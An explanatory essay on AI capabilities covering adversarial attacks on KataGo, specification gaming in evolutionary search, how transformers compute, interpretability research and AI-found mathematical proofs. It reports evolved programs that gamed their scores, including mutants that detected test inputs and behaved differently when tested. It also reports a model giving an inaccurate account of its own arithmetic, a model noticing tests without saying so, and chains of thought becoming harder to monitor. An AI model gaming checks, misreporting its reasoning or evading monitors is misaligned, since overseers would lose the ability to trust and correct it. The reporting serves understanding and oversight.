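Ju, Wu and colleagues partly fixed this in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) by mixing the two types of network, which cut an existing attacker's success rate from about 70% to 24%. They didn't show how the mixed network would do against an attacker trained to beat it, and attackers trained against the three earlier defences defeated all of them. In December 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still listed these attacks among the known weaknesses of Go programs.

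Critics can fairly take this as evidence that KataGo doesn't understand Go the way people do, since it lacks a concept that amateurs pick up easily. Any claim of superhuman play also needs conditions, because KataGo is superhuman in ordinary games against strong players but not against someone who has learned this trick. But none of this supports the premise about foresight. KataGo's developer knew its rules better than anyone and didn't foresee the weakness. Even after others had demonstrated it, he couldn't predict which versions of the attack would get past his repairs.

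### When the score isn't quite the goal

In chess and Go, the rules define winning exactly. For most other tasks, a programmer has to write a score that stands in for the real goal, and a search may get a high score in ways the programmer never considered.

Evolutionary algorithms are a simple kind of search. The program copies candidate designs with small random changes, scores the copies, keeps the best and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories of such programs surprising the people who ran them.

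In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground for ten seconds. He hoped they would evolve limbs or move like snakes, but they became tall and stiff and fell over, which gave them a high speed. Some turned somersaults to go further. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

In 1997 students at the University of Texas at Austin held a competition for programs that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by playing an extremely distant square. The opposing programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, and so lost.

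Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a program mutated, he tested the mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds eventually rose anyway. He had used the same inputs in every test, so mutants that happened to stop copying when they received those inputs had survived. When he made the test inputs look like normal ones, programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that boosted their speed, so many passed the test by luck.

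Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the stories don't show how often this happens. The results are also easy to understand in hindsight, but the researchers who wrote the scoring rules didn't foresee what would score well. Samuel argued that a machine's goals come from its programmer. That was true in each of these cases, but the programmer had written down something slightly different from what they wanted.

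A score can also reward surprise. In *Evaluating In Silico Creativity*, Veeriah, Barbero and colleagues (2025) describe training neural networks to compose chess puzzles. They trained the networks on four million existing puzzles, then rewarded them for new positions with a single winning move, which a strong chess program could find but a weak one couldn't. The networks generated about four million positions. Software ranked these by reward and sorted them by theme, and people picked the best for a booklet.

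Three chess puzzle experts reviewed the booklet in October 2025. All three admired a position in which White gives up both rooks so that a misplaced queen can retreat to the corner and start a winning attack. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler praised another for combining two themes he had never seen together. But the reviewers found some puzzles trivial or unrealistic, and grandmaster Jonathan Levitt thought the endgame compositions weren't yet good enough to win prizes. The reviewers knew that AI had generated the puzzles. People had also selected the puzzles they saw, so the review reflects the system's best output rather than its typical output.

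### What people have learned from the programs

If a program finds good ideas that its programmers didn't have, people may be able to learn them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four grandmasters ideas extracted from AlphaZero.

The researchers treated a concept as a weighted combination of the numbers that the network calculates internally for a position. To find concepts that guide a plan, they looked for combinations that gave higher values along the line of play AlphaZero's search chose than along the lines it rejected, while using as few of the numbers as possible. They kept a concept only if it reflected patterns in AlphaZero's games that were missing from human games and if another AI system could learn it from examples.

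Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
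| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster attempted 12 to 16 puzzles at each stage, so these percentages represent 13 correct answers out of 52 before and 24 out of 52 after. The fourth grandmaster improved by a single puzzle. The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, easier puzzles in the final stage or familiarity with the kind of moves AlphaZero plays. It is therefore encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the concepts themselves.

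The grandmasters' comments give a better idea of what was new. In one position, AlphaZero planned to push the pawn in front of its own king to open lines on that side of the board, a plan one grandmaster called "not natural". Another concept involved playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle of this kind before seeing any calculations, but missed the move in a new puzzle after seeing them. Schut and colleagues suggest that learning general principles, such as getting the king to safety early, makes people overlook moves that break them.

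Go players have had ten years to learn from programs, and in July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo. He took a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, because he thought people couldn't beat AI in an even game. In the first game, KataGo's second move was one that people rarely play. Shin estimated that the move lost the program about a point, but Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that it made his month of preparation useless, and he lost the game.

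Shin won the second game after following a long, intricate opening sequence, of the kind players have taken up since AlphaGo, for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He then won the third game and the match. Some analysts had thought he might need a six-stone handicap. In The Korea Times's *Humans strike back* (2026), the professional player Park Jung-sang credited the result to a decade of training with AI, and said that without it even three stones would have been difficult.

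## What are the steps inside a language model, and what do they add up to?

A language model's network turns text into a probability for each possible next piece of text, much as AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a probability for each move. To write an answer, a short program picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Almost all current language models are transformers, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017.

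### One token's path through the network

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a small transformer by today's standards. Suppose it reads "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Software first splits the text into tokens, most of them whole words in this case, from a fixed list of 50,257. The last token, "is", then goes through these stages:

1. The program looks up "is" in a table and finds a list of 1,600 numbers. It adds another 1,600 numbers that depend only on the token's position in the text. The result is the token's vector.
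2. In the attention stage, the program multiplies the vector by grids of weights to get three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the key of every token so far, which gives each of those tokens a score. It then takes an average of their values in which high-scoring tokens count for more. GPT-2 XL does this 25 times in parallel with different weights, and adds the combined result to the vector.
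3. In the feed-forward stage, the program multiplies the vector by another grid to get 6,400 numbers, one for each neuron in the layer. It applies a simple function to each number, multiplies the results by a further grid to get back to 1,600 numbers, and adds these to the vector.
4. The program repeats the attention and feed-forward stages in 48 layers, each with its own weights.
5. It compares the final vector with the table entry for each of the 50,257 tokens and turns the resulting scores into probabilities.

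The program also rescales the vector along the way to keep its numbers in a manageable range. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, give the equations for each stage. To compare a query q with a key k, the program multiplies them number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the length of the lists. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares:

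share of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all the tokens

If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The simple function in the feed-forward stage is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. (GPT-2 uses a smoother version.) It looks trivial, but the network depends on it. Multiplying by one grid and then by another has the same effect as multiplying once by a third grid, so without ReLU the whole stage would amount to a single multiplication. With it, two neurons are enough to compute XOR, which took four NAND gates:

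XOR(a, b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

No weighted sum of a and b can do this, whatever the weights are.

### Counting the arithmetic

For each token, the program multiplies each weight in a grid by one number and adds the product to a running total, which makes about two operations per weight. In GPT-2 XL, each layer has about 10 million weights for attention and 20 million for the feed-forward stage, so the 48 layers have about 1.47 billion weights. Scoring the possible next tokens uses another 80 million weights. One token therefore takes about 3.1 billion operations. Comparing the token with 1,000 earlier tokens adds about 10%.

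Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 32 billion weights and needs about 64 billion operations per token. A 500-token answer, a little under 400 words, takes about 32 trillion operations. A person doing one operation a second without sleep would need about a million years to work it out by hand.

The largest models have many more weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* (2026). Doubling that number overstates the work done per token, because models of this size usually use only a fraction of their weights for each one.

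### Training

Nobody chooses the weights. They start as random numbers, and a training program corrects them. It shows the network some text, checks what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and calculates a loss, which is higher when that probability was lower. For each weight, the program then works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if the weight increased slightly. It changes every weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss:

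new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Imagine a model with a single weight w that chooses between two tokens, A and B, and gives A a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w starts at 0, A has a probability of 50%. Suppose the next token is A. With natural logarithms, the slope of the loss is −0.5, so a step size of 0.1 raises w to 0.05 and A's probability to just over 51%. After 100 such corrections, it is about 90%. In real text the next token is sometimes B, which pushes w back down. If A comes next 70% of the time, w hovers around 0.85, where the model gives A a probability of 70%.

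A real model has billions of weights, and the program finds all their slopes by working backwards from the output through the layers. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards, so training needs about six operations per weight per token. Training a model with 32 billion weights on ten trillion tokens of text takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Developers then train the model further by scoring its answers and again making small corrections to the weights.

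A basic training program takes a few hundred lines of code, none of which contain facts about Texas or rules for rhyming. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the company's Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that these strategies "arrive inscrutable to us".

### What one pass can compute

Theorists have studied what a transformer could do with the best possible weights. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and a prompt lists swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". The model must name the cup that hides the ball at the end. A person can follow the ball one swap at a time, but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand.

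The theory compares transformers with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

- The depth stays the same however long the input is.
- The number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.
- The gates are NOT, AND, OR and majority, and all except NOT can have any number of inputs. A majority gate, the basic kind of threshold gate, outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1.

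One pass of a transformer can only solve problems in TC⁰. In the usual proof, which Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, a small circuit of fixed depth replaces each part of a layer. Majority gates do the averaging in attention. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the whole circuit is fixed too. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider but not deeper.

The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, using a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed number of bits. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰*, proved that the limit still holds at far higher precision than anyone could use in practice. If the number of bits doesn't grow, the limit is tighter, and one pass can do no more than a fixed-depth circuit without majority gates. Such circuits provably can't tell whether most of the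 digits in an arbitrarily long string are 1s.

Most researchers believe that no circuit in TC⁰ can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer can do so in one pass. But nobody has proved that they are right, or even that TC⁰ is smaller than P, a class of problems that includes predicting Rule 110.

We can also infer little from the limit about lists of ordinary length. A network could work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on, which would cover 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. A model with dozens of layers may have enough layers to do this.

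### What a chain of thought adds

The cup problem becomes easy if the model can write down where the ball is after each swap. On each pass, the model then only has to read the latest position and the next swap. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and which problems it helps the model solve depends on its length. In the table, n is the length of the prompt.

| Length of the chain of thought | What a transformer can compute |
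|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | The cup problem and others like it, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps on a Turing machine |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved the result about P by showing how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. Each token it writes records one step of the machine: the new state, the symbol written and the direction in which the head moved. The transformer has no tape, so it has to work out what is on the current square from this record:

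1. It adds up all the head's moves so far to find where the head is now.
2. It finds the most recent step at which the head was in the same place.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote at that step.

There is a complication, because attention computes averages instead of sums. After i steps, it gives the head's position divided by i. A head on square 2 therefore shows up as 1 after two steps and as 0.5 after four, and a direct comparison would treat these as different squares. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by using the network's own rescaling operation. From the numbers x/i and 1/i, they form the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) and rescale it to length 1. The i cancels out, so the result depends only on the position x. Comparing two such lists, for positions q and k, gives:

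(qk + 1) / √((q² + 1)(k² + 1))

This equals 1 if q and k are the same and is smaller otherwise, so the attention stage can select the right step by taking the highest score.

The difference can be as tiny as it is for squares 1,000 and 1,001, where the score is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1. The proof therefore assumes an idealised form of attention that ignores everything except the highest score, whereas softmax always gives the other tokens some share. It also assumes small changes to the standard design, precision that grows with the length of the text, and room for text of any length, though real models can read only a limited amount at once. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens, even n² steps means writing a million tokens.

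Later work has removed some of the idealisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues that transformers with ordinary softmax attention can also imitate any Turing machine, given an unlimited chain of thought. They also cite a 2025 paper by Bavandpour and colleagues that proves minimum lengths for the chain of thought needed to solve several common algorithmic problems.

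The simplicity of a transformer's operations doesn't limit what it can eventually compute. A single pass is limited because it can run only a few operations in sequence, and writing more text removes that limit.

All of these results are about what a model could do with the right weights, but training may never find those weights. In the Rule 30 experiment by Finzi and colleagues, transformers made no progress at predicting a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. Yet with the right weights, a deep enough transformer could do this by gathering the 64 cells into one vector and applying the rule once in each layer. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking the theory to the behaviour of trained models a central challenge for the field.

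### A network that adds by turning a clock hand

Researchers have worked out exactly what method a few small models learned in training. The best-known example is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues described in 2023. They trained it to add two whole numbers and give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. A clock does the same with 12, so five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock.

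The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. Much later in training it began to get new sums right too. When Nanda and colleagues examined the weights, they found that the network had learned to treat numbers as angles, using a method that works like this:

1. Turn each number a into an angle, wa, where w is a whole number of full turns divided by 113. Store it as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
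2. Combine the two numbers using the school identity cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With only one value of w, the margin can be very small. If each unit turns the hand by 1/113 of a circle, an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. If each unit turns it by 14/113 of a circle, that answer scores only about 0.71, but an answer that is wrong by eight scores 0.998. The network used several values of w and added up the scores, and only the right answer gets the full score for all of them.

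A programmer would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead uses angles and trigonometry, which nobody programmed into it. This method developed through small corrections to the network's weights, and the researchers discovered it only by examining the trained network's internal calculations.

### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Large models are much harder to analyse. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Many of the model's neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its feed-forward stages. The substitute had 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers traced which features influenced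 which others on the way to an answer, then tested the result on the original model by suppressing or activating groups of features and watching how its output changed.

When the model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model worked in two stages, although it also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

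They also asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Although the model writes one token at a time, features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features there and activated one for "green", the likely final word changed. Doing the same at other points had no effect. They found features of this kind in about half the poems they looked at.

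Claude 3.5 Haiku added numbers using a method that schools don't teach. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the total while another computed its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together these give 95. The estimate can be rough, because only one of any ten consecutive whole numbers ends in 5. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but to add in some other way. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence of how it reached an answer.

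These are among the study's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it showed only a small part of what the model was doing. The substitute copies the original imperfectly, and the method doesn't explain why the attention stage picks out the tokens it does.

### Where the complexity is

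A language model works "without complex steps" in the sense that its arithmetic is simple. The most complex operations in a transformer are exponentials, divisions and square roots, which a chip builds from simpler ones. Someone with the weights and enough time could do all the calculations on paper.

The phrase is wrong as a description of the program, because the program includes the weights. Qwen3-32B's weights fill about 64 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. Even at one bit per weight, roughly what requential coding achieved for some language models, they would fill 4 gigabytes, as much as several thousand novels in plain text. The weights store the connection between Dallas and Texas and the model's method of adding. Lindsey and colleagues compare language models to living organisms, which are extremely intricate even though the principles of evolution are simple.

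Whether the steps are simple also depends on what counts as a step. A multiplication is simple, but finding a word that rhymes with "grab it" and fits a line about a carrot is also a step in writing the couplet, and it takes billions of multiplications. Explaining a model's behaviour usually requires describing these larger steps.

The LessWrong essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) argues that a language model's complexity comes mainly from its subject matter. A model that predicts all kinds of human writing has to represent a great deal about the world, so anything that did it as well as GPT-4 would be hard to understand, whatever its design. A commenter objected that if researchers ever fully understand a network, they can rewrite it as an ordinary program, so people might have been able to write such a program in the first place. The essay's author replied that an equivalent program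 may exist without anyone being able to find it except by training a network. The reply fits the evidence better so far, because nobody has written by hand a program that uses language nearly as well as a trained network.

### How much of it people can read

Researchers still disagree about how well people can understand a network's weights. For years, many thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have more concepts to represent than neurons. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for instance, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

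Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), argues that this was largely a mistake, which he had helped to make. He looked at the cat-and-car neuron again and concluded that it detects V shapes. In his view, neurons that seem to have several jobs usually started with one job and branched out from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

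His preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of those neurons.

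Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), thinks the work is important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for calling a neuron interpretable all changed. Cammarata himself says that the percentages depend on how strict that standard is. Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

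Nanda's other objection, which matters more for prediction, is that a label for what a neuron mostly does may leave out what it does in combination with others. He gives the fanciful example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires along with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. Similarly, an engineer who knew what every gate in a computer did couldn't work out from that alone what program the computer was running.

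Cammarata's company, Goodfire, has since published more evidence. A LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), summarises one result: removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a large model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This means the model's output for any given token depends mostly on a small share of its neurons, which should make the computation easier to trace. According to the post, nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether this also holds for their unpublished designs.

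Anthropic has a different approach, which translates a model's internal numbers into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. They train one copy to describe a vector of these numbers in words and the other to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the pair's reward, so the description has to carry information about the vector. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model seemed to have registered that it was being tested but hadn't written this in its output. The researchers confirmed these cases by other means, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

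The two best-known interpretability teams have both given up full understanding as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), and Anthropic's followed a year later. Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months.

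One reason for the change is that chains of thought are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The theory of transformers implies that some long calculations have to go through the text, but this is only limited reassurance, because the text doesn't have to make sense to a person and a model with many layers can do a lot in each pass.

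According to Lindsey, the worry about chains of thought makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

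## What has AI achieved in mathematics that people had not?

Researchers only partly understand how language models work, but they can check a mathematical proof without knowing how the model found it. A proof assistant breaks the argument into inference steps about as simple as the moves of a Turing machine, and checks every one. Several times in 2026, a program carried out a long series of simple steps and found a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades without success, and the proof passed this check.

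### How Lean checks a proof

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could do this by hand in theory, but there are so many steps that they leave it to software. Mathematicians mostly use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

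```
theorem swap_and (p q : Prop)
    (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two statements, p and q. In the second line, h stands for a proof of "p and q", and the claim after the colon is "q and p". The third line is the proof. `h.right` is the part of h that proves q, and `h.left` is the part that proves p. `And.intro` combines a proof of one statement and a proof of another into a proof of both, in that order. The result is a proof of "q and p", which matches the claim, so Lean accepts it. With `h.left` first, the result would be a proof of "p and q", and Lean would reject it even though the theorem is true.

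Longer proofs use shortcuts, which one part of Lean expands into small steps like these. A small program called the kernel then checks the steps. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can check that a company's accounts add up without knowing the business. People writing proofs can also use Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

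The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Someone trying to state Fermat's Last Theorem might write that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But in Lean the natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

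Nobody could prove that false statement, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* tests small files with misleading definitions, and three pass every automatic check. Only a person who reads the definitions can catch the problem. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends stricter checks for them.

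Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for most research. In 1998, Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, the journal's twelve referees were only 99% sure it was right. Hales then led a project to check it by computer, which took about 20 work-years and produced a formal proof of about 500,000 lines. Hales also reports that Anthropic's AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026, using 13 million lines. Mathematicians had already proved that theorem in the 1990s, so the AI was translating existing mathematics into formal language, whereas the results below are new.

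### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. If the points form a row with gaps of 1, there are n − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has about 2n, because each point inside it has four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points.

Erdős improved on this by shrinking the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a circle of radius √65 around a grid point passes through 16 others. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 therefore gives each inner point 16 neighbours at distance 1, for about 8n pairs in a large grid. Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, so larger grids can give more pairs per point. This method gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement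 could give substantially more pairs.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May 2026 that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The model didn't calculate δ. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine mathematicians simplified the proof and got a value of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. One of them, Will Sawin, then found an argument that raises it to 0.014. Both values are small, but any fixed δ above zero is enough to disprove the conjecture.

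The points of an ordinary grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. They belong to a number field, a system of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The new proof uses a sequence of number fields whose degree, or number of dimensions, keeps increasing. It takes the points in a limited region of each field and projects them onto the plane.

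Each increase in the degree multiplies both the number of points and the number of neighbours per point. As an invented example, suppose a field of degree f gives N = 1,000^f points with 2^f neighbours each. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about N^0.1 neighbours, and the number of pairs is about N^1.1. This exponent stays the same as f grows, whereas the extra term in Erdős's exponent shrinks towards zero.

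### Why people missed it

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, lists what a mathematician would have needed to find this construction:

1. They had to spend a lot of time on the problem.
2. They had to try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had often said he believed it.
3. They had to think it worthwhile to extend the grid construction to other number fields.
4. They had to know enough class field theory, a branch of algebraic number theory, to see that suitable fields exist.

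Sawin explains why the third condition was hard to meet. The natural way to extend Erdős's construction is to choose one number field and take more and more points from it. This gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one chooses, so nothing suggests that a different field would help. The model instead kept the region fixed and changed the field. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample using different fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but considered it a frightening approach that takes a lot of time and often fails.

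The tools already existed, and Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent on the model's proof, but she adds that nobody had a particular reason to bring them together. This makes the feat look less mysterious, but the model still had an advantage because it could draw on the relevant number theory and work at length on an unlikely idea. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, says most of its written reasoning was about finding a counterexample.

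OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and ran the model on them. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lijie Chen used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof. The model came up with the proof in a single attempt, and people then improved the write-up using Codex, another OpenAI tool.

### Ten thousand agents

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the answer to a much more famous question. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, worth $1 million each.

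OpenAI's proof shows that such a breakdown is possible by describing a vortex that tightens and spins ever faster while the fluid's total energy stays finite. An outside force acts on the flow. Real water can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must stop describing it accurately before that point. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI.

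About 10,000 AI agents, copies of an unreleased model that could work independently and send each other messages, found the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that mathematicians at OpenAI directed them. The work had three main stages, with figures from International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*:

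| Stage | Agents | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without internal friction | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| The Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours |
| Translation into Lean | Another AI model | 17 hours |

The agents wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, or about 100 billion words, while working on Navier–Stokes. A person reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 700 years to read them all. Nobody could have followed the work as it happened, so people mainly contributed by choosing the target, starting with an easier problem and deciding how many agents to use.

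OpenAI also had a hint. It began work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem. Their result turned out to be about the Euler equations with an outside force, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had proved it first. People can take such a rumour as a sign that a problem is worth a large effort, even though it contains no mathematics.

### OpenAI's October release

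In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once, an event that mathematicians now call "The Drop", according to Understanding AI. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit distance proof, had described this approach in May. He wrote that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while the most productive AI systems go through entire lists of problems and solve some of them.

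A low success rate matters little if failed attempts use few resources and someone can reliably recognise the successes. Lean helps people recognise them, but only about 45% of the 722 papers Buzzard counted in the release came with Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code.

Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main claim. Buzzard found that the code for about 38 of 290 theorems didn't even state the main theorem. One paper, for example, contains a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard saw no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. But in November people still hadn't done those checks for many of the papers.

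### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The sum has a finite value only for some values of s, but the function extends naturally to nearly all complex numbers. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann hypothesized that every other zero has a real part of 1/2.

These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by less than √x × ln(x) / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate is off by about 38,000.

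In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a smaller result along the way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reported that Alpöge began serious work with Claude the same day. He and Claude made the decisive advance on 15 November, and the next day they extended the proof to a more general hypothesis. Alpöge published the proof on 20 November, while forecasters had expected one around 2035.

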